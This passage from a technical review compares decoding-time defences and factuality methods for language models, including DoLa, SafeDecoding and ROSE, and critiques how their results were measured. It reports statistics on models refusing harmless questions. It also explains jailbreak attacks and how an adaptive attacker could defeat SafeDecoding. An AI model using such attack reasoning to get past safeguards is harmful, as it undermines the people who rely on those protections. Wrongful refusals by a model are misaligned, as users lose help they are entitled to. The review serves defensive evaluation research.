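Chawla and colleagues scored the same answers by refusal phrases and with judge models. The judges rated 66.5% of answers on AdvBench harmless before steering and 97.2% after it, a gain of 31 points, compared with 53 points by refusal phrases. Much of the difference comes from models without chat training, which often reply to a harmful request with repetitive or incoherent text that contains no refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm. By the judges' measure, the phrase count therefore overstates the harm that the method prevented, although Chawla and colleagues call the count conservative and treat its gain as a lower bound.

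Phrase counts can also be misleading. With a Llama chat model as AlignBeam's safety model, the judge rated 99.6% of the answers on AdvBench harmless, but the share containing refusal phrases fell from 17.5% to 7.1%, which would suggest that AlignBeam had made the model less safe. The count missed refusals because the Llama model declines politely in words that are not on the list of 22 phrases. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same measure, and a low rate by phrase count is convincing only if a harm rating agrees with it, as it did for SafeDecoding on Vicuna.

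A judge's rating still depends on the attacks. Xu and colleagues generated their attack prompts for each model alone, not for the combination of a model and its expert. Someone who knew about SafeDecoding would try to make the attack work on both. In the example with "Sure" and "I", an attack that changed the expert's probabilities to 0.60 for "Sure" and 0.25 for "I" would still fail, because the formula magnifies the remaining difference between the two models. At 0.70 and 0.15, the scores would be 0.50 and 0.35, and the answer would start with "Sure". If the attack worked as well on the expert as on the original model, their probabilities would be the same and the formula would change nothing.

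Xu and colleagues foresee such attacks and suggest making them harder by randomizing α and the number of steered tokens, but they did not test this. Chawla and colleagues leave out adaptive attacks and multi-turn conversations. The experiments provide good evidence that these methods stop many known attacks on models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, especially models with incomplete safety training. They provide much less reason to expect the same success rates against an attacker who can study the defence and try again.

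## Repeating the factuality results on other models

Chuang and colleagues developed DoLa on the first LLaMA models, and most of their evidence comes from that family. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, ran it on ten models from seven families. They found a clear gain on TruthfulQA in only two, one of which was the original LLaMA-7B. (The paper's total of 36 models belongs to its tests of two other methods, which edit hidden states.)

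### DoLa on ten models

Da Silva and colleagues used multiple-choice TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. They did not retest DoLa's gains on written answers because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 models used to score those answers.

For each model they tried four ranges of layers with the usual plausibility cut of 0.1, kept the best range, and then tried cuts from 0 (no cut) to 0.9. This makes nine settings per model and test. They reported the one with the highest MC1 or, for FACTOR, the highest accuracy. Choosing the best of nine settings on the test questions themselves flatters a method, which makes a lack of improvement more convincing. The table gives percentages for ordinary decoding, then for DoLa:

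| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR, news part |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
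| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

LLaMA-7B's FACTOR accuracy rose by a similar amount in both studies, from 58.5% to 62.5% in the replication and from 58.3% to 62.0% in the original. But the improvement mostly doesn't carry over to other models.

An appendix gives different baselines for three of the models. Compared with the appendix baseline for Qwen 2 7B, DoLa would show a small gain instead of a loss. But that baseline is probably a copying error, because it matches one of the model's DoLa results to four decimals on all three TruthfulQA measures.

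Qwen 2 72B fell 17 points partly because Da Silva and colleagues chose the setting with the highest MC1, which used a cut of 0.5, much stricter than the usual one. With the same layers and the usual cut, MC2 was 59.7, a loss of about three points. DoLa still didn't help this model, since MC1 stayed below the baseline at every setting they tried.

The cut also matters for the two models that gained. In a multiple-choice test, a supplied answer can contain tokens that the model would almost never generate, and the cut gives such an answer a very low score. LLaMA-7B's MC1 was 31.8 without the cut. With the usual cut it was 25.5, which is slightly below ordinary decoding. On FACTOR, the model's gain almost disappeared without the cut, and no tested setting gave it both gains. Pythia's gain on TruthfulQA also came without a cut, but removing the cut on FACTOR lowered its accuracy to 28.3%, close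 to the 25% expected from guessing.

Chuang and colleagues report using a cut of 0.1. However, when they scored LLaMA-7B in the same way as the replication, their three TruthfulQA results (31.9, 52.2 and 28.2) nearly matched the replication's results without a cut (31.8, 52.0 and 28.0). With the cut, the replication got 25.5, 44.1 and 19.3. Perhaps the original program switched off the cut for this test, or penalised removed tokens less.

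Da Silva and colleagues did not test every combination of layer range and cut. They chose the range with the cut on, then removed the cut only for that range. LLaMA-7B improved with the upper half of its layers and no cut. They never tried this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral or OLMo, because the full range had done best with the cut on. That combination might have helped one of these models, but Sun's negative results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct make this less likely.

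### The missing softmax

The original multiple-choice scores also depend on how the program adds up token scores. Normally, a softmax turns DoLa's raw scores, the log ratios between the two layers, into probabilities, and the program sums their logarithms over the whole answer. For multiple-choice TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax and summed the raw scores. They explain in an appendix that they did this because it gave better results. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 drops from 64 to 52.

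The trouble with raw scores is that they can be positive, so a longer answer can win simply by having more tokens. Suppose the question is what colour a polar bear's skin is, each word is one token, and the softmax lowers every score by 3:

| Answer | Tokens | Raw score per token | Raw total | Score per token after softmax | Total after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is white" (false) | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 | −3 |
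| "It is black under its fur" (true) | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | −1.5 | −9 |

Each token of the true answer scores lower than each token of the false one, but the true answer has the higher raw total. If these were the only two answers, the true one would get 95% of the probability based on the raw totals but 0.2% after the softmax.

Da Silva and colleagues found that the raw scores were all positive. This is plausible for the words of a sensible answer, because the last layer usually gives them a much higher probability than an early layer does. It can't be true of the whole vocabulary, because each layer's probabilities add up to 1.

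Ordinary scoring is also affected by answer length. It adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which are never above zero, so each extra token can only lower the total. The original evaluation therefore compared a baseline that penalised long answers with a version of DoLa that rewarded them.

To see how much this matters, Da Silva and colleagues dropped the contrast altogether. They took the last layer's logits, shifted them so that none was negative, added 20 to each, and summed them without a softmax. A softmax would have cancelled the constant, but without one it raised MC2 on all ten models, usually by about as much as DoLa did when scored in the same way. The table shows MC2 for five of them:

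| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Constant added, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

For Llama 3 8B and Mistral, the apparent gain of about 15 points comes entirely from the scoring. When the scoring is corrected, about half of LLaMA-7B's gain and most of Pythia's remain.

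One of Chuang and colleagues' own results also fits this account. They tried using the word-embedding layer, which comes before any of the network's processing, as the reference. Without the softmax, this gave LLaMA-7B an MC2 of 61.7, almost as high as the 63.8 from the tuned range. If the gain came mainly from knowledge added in the later layers, the choice of reference should probably have mattered more.

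A reward for length helps only if true answers tend to be longer, and Da Silva and colleagues found several questions on which the longest answer was the right one. TruthfulQA has other superficial cues. According to *judging by the cover*, an audit of the test, 25% of its true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. TurnTrout (2025) reports in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's developers have since introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, which they kept similar in length and format where possible (*new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*). A gain on that version would be better evidence of truthfulness than a gain on the original.

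### Do early layers contain a useful signal?

Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa's basic assumption, that factual knowledge builds up from layer to layer, is wrong for most models. They computed next-token probabilities at every layer on TruthfulQA and tracked the correct answer, an incorrect answer and the top-ranked token. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both started low and began to rise sharply at the same layer. Before that layer, the probabilities are little help in telling which answer is true.

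If an early layer rates all tokens alike, DoLa without a cut is the same as ordinary decoding. Suppose the last layer gives a false token a probability of 0.5 and a true one 0.3, while the early layer gives each 0.00001. The ratios are 50,000 and 30,000, so the odds still favor the false token 5 to 3. The results for several models were close to this. Without the cut, Llama 3 8B scored 48.84 on MC2 with DoLa, the same as its baseline, and OLMo and Mistral scored within 0.05 points of theirs.

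The explanation works less well for the other models. An uninformative reference should leave the scores unchanged, but the Qwen 2 models got worse. Da Silva and colleagues also describe the simultaneous rise without making an exception for LLaMA-7B or Pythia. If it happens in those models too, it can't explain why DoLa helped them. Two answers that start to rise at the same layer may also separate later, so a contrast with a higher layer could still be informative.

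They looked for differences between the models that might explain the results, but found no clear pattern in features such as the number of layers, the number of attention heads and vocabulary size. They also suspected the second stage of training, on higher-quality text, that some recent models go through. But OLMo already showed the sudden late rise after 100 billion tokens of training, and the second stage made no significant difference.

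They also suggest that the amount of training text may matter. The two models that gained on TruthfulQA, Pythia and LLaMA-7B, were trained on the least, 300 billion and about a trillion tokens respectively. The others were trained on at least 2 trillion, except Mistral, whose total is not public. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on two models, and OLMo showed the late rise after less training than either.

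The measurements are therefore consistent with the failure but don't establish its cause. A direct test would be to replace the early layer's probabilities with equal ones, or with those from an unrelated question, and check whether the scores change.

The readout, which multiplies a layer's output by the final output matrix, may also be unreliable for early layers in larger models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a fact and a contrary statement in the prompt. The first 15 layers had almost no effect on either token's logit, and the last layer alone contributed about half of the final logits. One possible reason is that early layers hold information that this readout misses. This would not change the explanation for DoLa, which uses the same readout, but contrasting layers with a better readout might have a larger effect.

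### Replies and later tests

DoLa's developers don't seem to have published a reply to the replication. Their code page, Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"*, doesn't mention it and supports only the first LLaMA models. The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues still describes DoLa as a way to improve factual knowledge, on the grounds that such knowledge is located in specific layers.

Some later work keeps the contrast but looks for a better reference. *PruneCD* (2025) found that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa's rule for picking the early layer nearly always chose the lowest one in the range, although the choice is meant to vary from token to token. Similarly, Da Silva and colleagues found that for Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, the lower half of the layers and the full range gave TruthfulQA scores identical to four decimals, which suggests that the rule was not choosing layers from the upper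 half. *PruneCD* instead uses a pruned copy of the model as the reference, and reports that this matched or beat other decoding methods on question answering with Mistral-7B-Instruct. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's formula but uses the model's attention to select the layer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 layer-contrast settings on 200 questions that a model confidently got wrong and 200 that it confidently got right. The researchers decided in advance that a setting had to preserve at least 97% of the right answers. With Mistral-7B, a mild contrast with the next-to-last layer corrected no errors and spoiled two right answers. A contrast with layer 20 corrected 22 errors but spoiled 16 right answers, far more than the limit allowed. The best result they list within the limit, on a 36-layer model, corrected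 four errors and spoiled no right answers. Counting corrections and losses separately is more informative than a single accuracy score, which would show the layer-20 result as a small improvement.

Differences between layers can still help to detect false answers. *TriLens* (2026) trained a classifier on how far each layer's predictions diverge from the last layer's, the same quantity that DoLa uses to choose a layer. The classifier rated a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random true one 76% of the time on HaluEval and 85% on another dataset, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used the uncertainty at each layer did better, with 91% and 92%, and adding the divergences barely improved it. TurnTrout advises against using HaluEval at all. In any case, DoLa has to identify which token would make an answer true, and detecting that an answer is probably false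 isn't enough to do that.

### The same doubts about image-and-text models

Researchers have tested contrastive decoding more thoroughly in models that describe images, usually to stop them from mentioning objects that aren't in the image. The reference is the same model given a degraded input, such as an image with added noise. These methods use the subtraction formula with the leading factor, plus the plausibility cut.

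In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang examined results on POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "Yes" for half of the questions. On one part of the test, LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "Yes" only 39.2% of the time. The noisy-image contrast raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, the model already answered "Yes" too often, 54.0% of the time. The contrast raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

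This happened because the model mostly answered "No" when given a noisy image, so subtracting those predictions pushed the answer towards "Yes" whether or not the object was there.

Yin and colleagues then tried two controls that push towards "Yes" without any contrast. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other chose "Yes" whenever the two answers had similar probabilities. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding on the part where models said "Yes" too rarely:

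| Method | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | Qwen-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 88.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| "Yes" when the probabilities are close | 89.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% |

The plausibility cut separately improved results when the model sampled its answers. In one example, the model gave the right answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling would give the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. A cut of 0.1 removes "Yes" and leaves only "No". On a more balanced part of POPE, the cut alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that it accounts for nearly all of the gains from contrastive decoding. Their figures support a weaker claim, since the cut alone gave between about half and nine tenths of the noisy-image method's gain. The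 rest may come from the push towards "Yes", but that experiment doesn't isolate the push's effect.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues extended the critique in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They replaced the contrast with one constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy on POPE, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They also found that the noisy-image contrast pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's wrong "Yes" answers further towards "Yes".

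The model's hidden states contained the information needed for a proper correction, since from layer 8 onwards a simple classifier could use them to tell whether the object was in the image. But the reference contained much of the same information, so subtracting it cancelled most of that information out. The test could detect a helpful effect at least nine times smaller than the shifts the methods produced, though this analysis covers only one model and one benchmark.

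When the models wrote captions, greedy decoding did better than the contrastive methods on all three models. For LLaVA, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image was 57.4% with sampling, 57.2% with the noisy-image contrast, 53.4% with the cut alone and 50.0% with greedy decoding. When Bendre and colleagues kept the cut but replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the share was 51.4%.

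These results don't directly apply to text. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for DoLa's written TruthfulQA answers and its reasoning tests, so the cut can't have improved those results by making sampling more like greedy decoding. It may have helped in this way in their chatbot comparison, where they sampled answers to 80 questions and GPT-4 generally preferred the ones written with DoLa. Testing the cut alone would show how much of that preference came from contrasting layers.

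DoLa similarly pushed LLaMA-33B's answers in one direction, making "I have no comment" much less common. This raised the model's combined score for true and informative answers. A fair control would be a prompt that discourages that reply, like the prompt Yin and colleagues used to encourage "Yes".

These criticisms apply less to other text methods. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues changed only the reference, MC1 varied by more than eight points. A plausibility cut can't explain that difference, although cues in the style of TruthfulQA's answers might. In context-aware decoding, the reference is computed without the document, so subtracting it can't cancel information found only in the document.

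## Comparing methods on the same models and tests

Developers choose their own models, tests and scoring, so their results for different methods are hard to compare. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on the same four chat models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. It covers only methods that need no gradient-based training, which excludes SafeDecoding and DExperts because they rely on trained helper models. Only two of the eight methods, DoLa and ROSE, change logits.

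Four of the others change the prompt. One is Llama 2's standard safety instruction. SAGE has the model judge whether a request is safe before answering, Goal Prioritization adds a short policy and two example exchanges, and Intention Analysis first asks the model what the user is trying to do. The last two edit hidden states. Contrastive Activation Addition adds a fixed direction to them, with one version aimed at refusal and another at sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Spectral Editing of Activations moves hidden states towards those of good examples and away from those of bad ones, with separate versions for truthfulness and bias.

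Si and colleagues measured safety by counting how many of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench the models refused. They measured truthfulness with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and bias with BBQ, whose questions invite a stereotyped answer. To measure usefulness, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and had another language model grade written answers from 1 to 10. They also ran two jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, on all but the largest model, and counted how many harmless questions from XSTest were refused.

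### DoLa and ROSE

DoLa hardly changed TruthfulQA scores. Mistral's MC1 stayed at 48.7% whether DoLa took its reference layer from the lower or the upper half of the model, and its MC2, BBQ and MMLU scores also matched ordinary decoding to three digits. On Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, MC1 moved by at most 0.3 points, but the 70B model's MC1 fell from 41.1% to 38.2% with the upper layers.

Si and colleagues think their results differ from the original ones partly because their prompts had no example questions, while those of Chuang and colleagues did. That can't be the whole explanation, since Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the original gain on LLaMA-7B but found none on most newer models.

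DoLa's effects on safety were small and mostly in the right direction. The refusal rate for harmful requests changed by −1 to +4.5 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, when DoLa used the upper layers, the GCG attack's success rate fell from 58% to 52% and the AutoDAN attack's fell from 71% to 67.5%. With 200 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

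ROSE had much larger effects, though often not the intended ones. The table gives percentages for ordinary decoding, then for ROSE:

| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 67.5 → 82.5 | 98.5 → 99.0 | 90.5 → 83.0 | 88.0 → 70.0 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 48.7 → 56.1 | 31.5 → 34.8 | 30.7 → 44.8 | 41.1 → 53.1 |
| BBQ accuracy | 86.7 → 67.7 | 46.1 → 42.2 | 83.7 → 68.6 | 94.8 → 86.7 |
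| MMLU accuracy | 55.6 → 52.4 | 23.7 → 22.3 | 45.4 → 28.5 | 63.8 → 48.8 |
| GCG success | 78.0 → 18.0 | 39.5 → 30.5 | 58.0 → 14.0 | – |
| AutoDAN success | 76.0 → 25.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 71.0 → 21.5 | – |

Zhong and colleagues built ROSE for safety, but on both Llama 3.1 models it improved truthfulness and reduced refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. With ROSE, the 8B model refused 86% of requests with a GCG attack and 78.5% of those with AutoDAN, close to the 83% of plain requests it refused.

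Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe answers are hard to elicit from Llama 3.1, even with the reverse prompt. ROSE's subtraction formula shows how a reverse prompt that mostly produces refusals could make the model refuse less. Suppose the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.6 and a compliant opening 0.4, but the reverse prompt sounds so suspicious that these become 0.95 and 0.05. At a strength of 0.5, ROSE divides each response's original probability by the square root of its probability under the reverse prompt. Refusing then scores about 0.62 and complying about 1.79, so the model complies.

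Si and colleagues conclude that methods acting on the output generally have minimal impact on usefulness. This is true of DoLa, which never lowered MMLU scores, but ROSE lowered those of the two Llama 3.1 models by 17 and 15 points. ROSE did less harm to written answers, which MT-Bench grades. Mistral's grade fell from 8.18 to 7.16 and the 70B model's from 8.95 to 8.29, but that of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7.50 to 7.81.

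The MMLU loss may come from ROSE's prompt rather than its change to the logits. As Si and colleagues ran it, ROSE subtracts the logits under the reverse prompt from those under a positive prompt that asks for good behaviour, and a safety instruction can lower the score by itself. Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.4% with only Llama 2's standard safety instruction and 28.5% with ROSE. The two scores were also within 0.3 points of each other on Mistral and Llama 2. ROSE did clearly worse only on the 70B model, where it scored 48.8% against 55.7% with the instruction alone. Running ROSE's positive prompt alone would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the subtraction.

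Some of the MMLU scores are also no better than chance. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and Llama 2 scored 23.7% without any method, so it had no above-chance accuracy for a method to reduce. Five of the prompt settings, across two models, scored exactly 22.0%, as if the models had picked the same letter every time. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from models failing to handle the question format rather than losing knowledge.

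ROSE also interacts with watermarking, which raises the logits of a secret set of tokens so that a detector can recognise the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, these tokens' share of the output increased from 35.5% to 80.3% with ROSE, while DoLa left it near 35%. One likely reason is that plain subtraction flattens the probabilities when both prompts favour the same tokens, so a watermark added afterwards has more effect. Si and colleagues count this as an improvement because the watermark is easier to detect, but it also means the watermark has more influence on which words appear.

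### Prompts and edits to hidden states

Prompting usually raised refusals of harmful requests more than ROSE did. On Mistral, the four prompts raised the refusal rate from 67.5% to 90–100%. Goal Prioritization and Intention Analysis also cut the success rate of both attacks on Llama 3.1 8B to 3–5.5% and 1–1.5% respectively, compared with 14% and 21.5% for ROSE.

The prompts often made models refuse many more harmless questions. By Si and colleagues' count, Llama 2 already refused 40% of the harmless XSTest questions. This rose to 82% with Goal Prioritization, 91% with the standard safety instruction and 100% with the other two prompts, but stayed at 40% with ROSE. On Mistral, the rate rose from 9% to 12% with ROSE and to at least 23% with each prompt. The prompts also lowered BBQ accuracy on every model, and on Llama 3.1 8B each one lowered the MMLU score by at least as much as ROSE did.

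Some of these refusals are probably not real. Si and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase on a list that includes "I cannot" but also single words such as "harmful", "illegal" and "unethical". SAGE has the model discuss safety before it answers, so a helpful answer that first says the request isn't harmful would count as a refusal. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question with SAGE, but the score for its written answers on MT-Bench rose from 7.50 to 8.40. MT-Bench has different questions, so this doesn't prove that the count is wrong, but it makes a true refusal rate of 100% doubtful.

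Phrase counts can also overstate harm, as they did in the AlignBeam tests. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), which introduced SAGE, also tests another safety prompt, Self-Reminder, on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Keyword matching counted 98% of the answers to one jailbreak as successful attacks, but their average harm rating was 1.34, where 1 is the lowest score.

The harm from editing hidden states ranged from slight to severe. The truthfulness version of Spectral Editing raised Llama 2's MC1 from 31.5% to 33.4% and lowered its MT-Bench grade only from 6.96 to 6.63. The same method ruined the 70B model's writing. Its MT-Bench grade fell from 8.95 to 1.00, the lowest possible, while its MC1 went from 41.1% to 40.9% and its MMLU from 63.8% to 61.7%. Multiple-choice scores can evidently stay almost unchanged when a model can no longer write a usable answer.

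The sycophancy version of Contrastive Activation Addition cut Mistral's MT-Bench grade from 8.18 to 1.74 but left its MMLU score unchanged to three digits. The same was true of the refusal version, and of both versions on the two Llama 3.1 models. Perhaps the edits were not active during the MMLU test.

Si and colleagues mostly used settings from earlier work, and found that Spectral Editing settings that worked on Llama 2 and Mistral failed on Llama 3.1 8B. The bad results therefore show that these methods need tuning for each model, but not that well-tuned versions would fail. DoLa and ROSE were safer to apply without tuning in this comparison, though for DoLa this is largely because it has so little effect.

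### Combining methods

One might hope to get several benefits at once by combining a prompt, an edit to hidden states and a change of logits. Si and colleagues tried eight such combinations on Llama 2 7B. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects. The table shows four of them, with percentages except for MT-Bench:

| Combination | Harmful requests refused | MC1 | BBQ | Harmless questions refused | MT-Bench |
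|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 31.5 | 46.1 | 40 | 6.96 |
| Safety instruction, truthfulness edit, ROSE | 98.5 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 37 | 5.91 |
| Safety instruction, truthfulness edit, DoLa | 100 | 33.7 | 42.9 | 83 | 6.20 |
| Intention Analysis, truthfulness edit, ROSE | 100 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 81 | 6.34 |
| Safety instruction, bias edit, DoLa | 83.5 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 30 | 1.00 |

Si and colleagues call the combination of the safety instruction, truthfulness edit and DoLa the best overall. That ranking is hard to accept because the combination doubles the share of harmless questions that the model refuses. Replacing only DoLa with ROSE lowers that share from 83% to 37%, though the model then answers three more of the 200 harmful requests. This fits the explanation for Llama 3.1. If the reverse prompt also makes Llama 2 refuse harmless questions, subtracting the logits it produces removes many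 of the refusals that the safety instruction added.

Llama 2 already refused 197 of the 200 harmful requests in this experiment, which left little room to improve its safety. Mistral, which refused 135, would have been a fairer test of whether three methods can help with three aims. The experiment also tested each method at only one strength, and weaker versions might combine better.

### Other comparisons

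*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared ROSE and Self-CD with five methods that edit hidden states, including its own, on three models and seven jailbreaks. GPT-4o, rather than a phrase list, judged whether each answer was a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, ROSE reduced GCG's success rate from 40% to 6% and AutoDAN's from 70% to 17%. These results are close to those of Si and colleagues, so ROSE's resistance to these attacks is unlikely to be an artefact of using phrase lists to detect refusals.

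The protection did not carry over well to other models. Averaged over the seven attacks, ROSE cut the attack success rate from 62% to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 70% to 49% on Gemma 2 9B, but only from 59% to 55% on Qwen2.5 7B. InferAligner, which edits hidden states only when an input looks unsafe, was more consistent, with success rates between 28% and 34% on all three models. The method from *AdaSteer* did best, with rates of 8% to 14%, though its developers ran the comparison and tuned the method on a separate set of jailbreaks. With Self-CD, which is meant to reduce needless refusals, the share of harmless requests that the models answered changed by no more than about one percentage point.

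The two studies found very different effects of ROSE on usefulness. Zhao and colleagues had a judge compare each method's answers to ordinary requests with those of the unmodified model, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. ROSE won only 1.0% to 2.8% of these comparisons and Self-CD 1.0% to 2.3%, while the methods that edit hidden states won between 38% and 50%. Si and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B received the same grade on similar requests, 7.73, with and without ROSE.

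A fault in how the program ran contrastive decoding, or a strength high enough to flatten the probabilities, seems a more likely cause of this result than the methods themselves making answers slightly worse. A pairwise comparison can exaggerate a small loss of quality, since a method whose answers are always slightly worse loses every time. But ROSE and Self-CD have opposite aims, and it would be surprising if both made nearly every answer worse on all three models. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss the result.

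SafeDecoding, which Si and colleagues left out, appears in a comparison by researchers who developed none of the well-known decoding methods. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested 16 defences on Llama 3.1 8B. They applied nine jailbreaks to 50 harmful requests each, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether the answers gave real help, with manual checks. They also measured wrongful refusals and the quality of answers on the 250 harmless questions in XSTest. The table gives percentages for some of the defences:

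| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions refused | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 8.0 | 76.0 |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6 | 6.4 | 75.2 |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 20.2 | 7.2 | 76.5 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4 | 22.0 | 75.3 |
| Goal Prioritization | 6.2 | 17.6 | 63.2 |
| Intention Analysis | 4.2 | 32.4 | 69.2 |
| JBShield | 3.6 | 87.6 | 32.2 |
| SafeProbing | 5.1 | 6.4 | 74.6 |

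SafeDecoding roughly halved the success rate of attacks without making the model refuse more harmless questions. Most of the prompts in the table stopped more attacks than SafeDecoding but caused two to four times as many wrongful refusals, much as Si and colleagues found. JBShield, which edits hidden states, stopped nearly all attacks but also refused most of the harmless questions. SafeProbing, which checks during generation whether the model has detected a safety problem, was the exception to this trade-off. It stopped far more attacks than SafeDecoding, with the same rate of wrongful refusals.

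SafeDecoding's effect varied widely between attacks. It cut AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to 28% and a cipher attack's from 40% to zero, but DeepInception's rose from 42% to 44%. Xu and colleagues had cut DeepInception's rate to zero on Vicuna, but they measured success by counting refusal phrases, which may explain some of the difference.

Mia and colleagues also ran the defences on Qwen3.5-4B, a much newer model that reasons before it answers, using the 200 plainly worded harmful requests in XSTest. Without a defence, the model gave harmful help in 3.7% of cases. With SafeDecoding it did so in 4.2%, while wrongful refusals rose from 2.4% to 15.6% and answer quality fell from 76.4% to 57.1%. A loss of reasoning may explain these results. SafeDecoding cut reasoning from about 1,020 tokens per answer to 11, probably because steering the opening tokens made the model start its answer at once.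 Self-Reminder, which adds a few sentences to the prompt, cut harmful help to 1.0% and raised quality to 81.6%, though wrongful refusals rose to 4.8%.

Neither Si nor Mia and their colleagues tested reward-guided decoding. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) compares a new reward-guided method, designed to intervene only when needed, with Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS (which resamples parts of an answer). The new method balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other three but kept the output closer to the original model's. The others intervened more often and made answers worse even when the original ones were already safe. The new method's developers ran this comparison themselves, but the result is plausible for any method that adjusts every token.

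All these comparisons used known attacks. Si and colleagues generated theirs with standard settings and measured how well they transferred, so nobody searched for prompts that would defeat DoLa or ROSE specifically. Some recent models also resist such attacks without any defence. In tests reported in *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B withstood 94.6% of attacks from the same seven families and Llama 3.2 3B withstood 95.0%, although Gemma 3 4B withstood only 42.7%. When a model already stops nearly all of these attacks, we can't tell from them whether changing the logits adds any protection. *TERM* also repeats Zhao and colleagues' attack results for ROSE and Self-CD, so it adds no independent evidence about those methods.

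## Experiments on how strongly and when to intervene

Most of the comparisons above tested each method at only one strength. Testing a method at several strengths gives a trade-off curve between the rate of harmful answers and answer quality. Changing the logits at only some tokens is an improvement if it gives fewer harmful answers at the same quality, or better quality at the same rate of harmful answers.

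### Raising the strength

In a pilot study for *CARE*, Hu and colleagues measured how the strength of intervention affects safety and quality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. At every token, they subtracted the logits of a reference model, an "uncensored" version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompted to obey every command and ignore moral and legal limits. As the strength α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. They measured quality by having GPT-4o compare each response with one GPT-4o had written. For responses that had been safe without intervention, the quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

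They conclude that steering every token of every answer does too much damage to harmless text. The formula points to a narrower explanation. They used plain subtraction, which multiplies the logits by 1 − α wherever the two models agree. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so the effective temperature at those tokens was 0.7/(1 − α). The table shows what this does to three tokens that both models give probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01:

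| Strength α | Effective temperature | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.96, 0.04, 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.91, 0.08, 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.81, 0.16, 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 0.61, 0.27, 0.12 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

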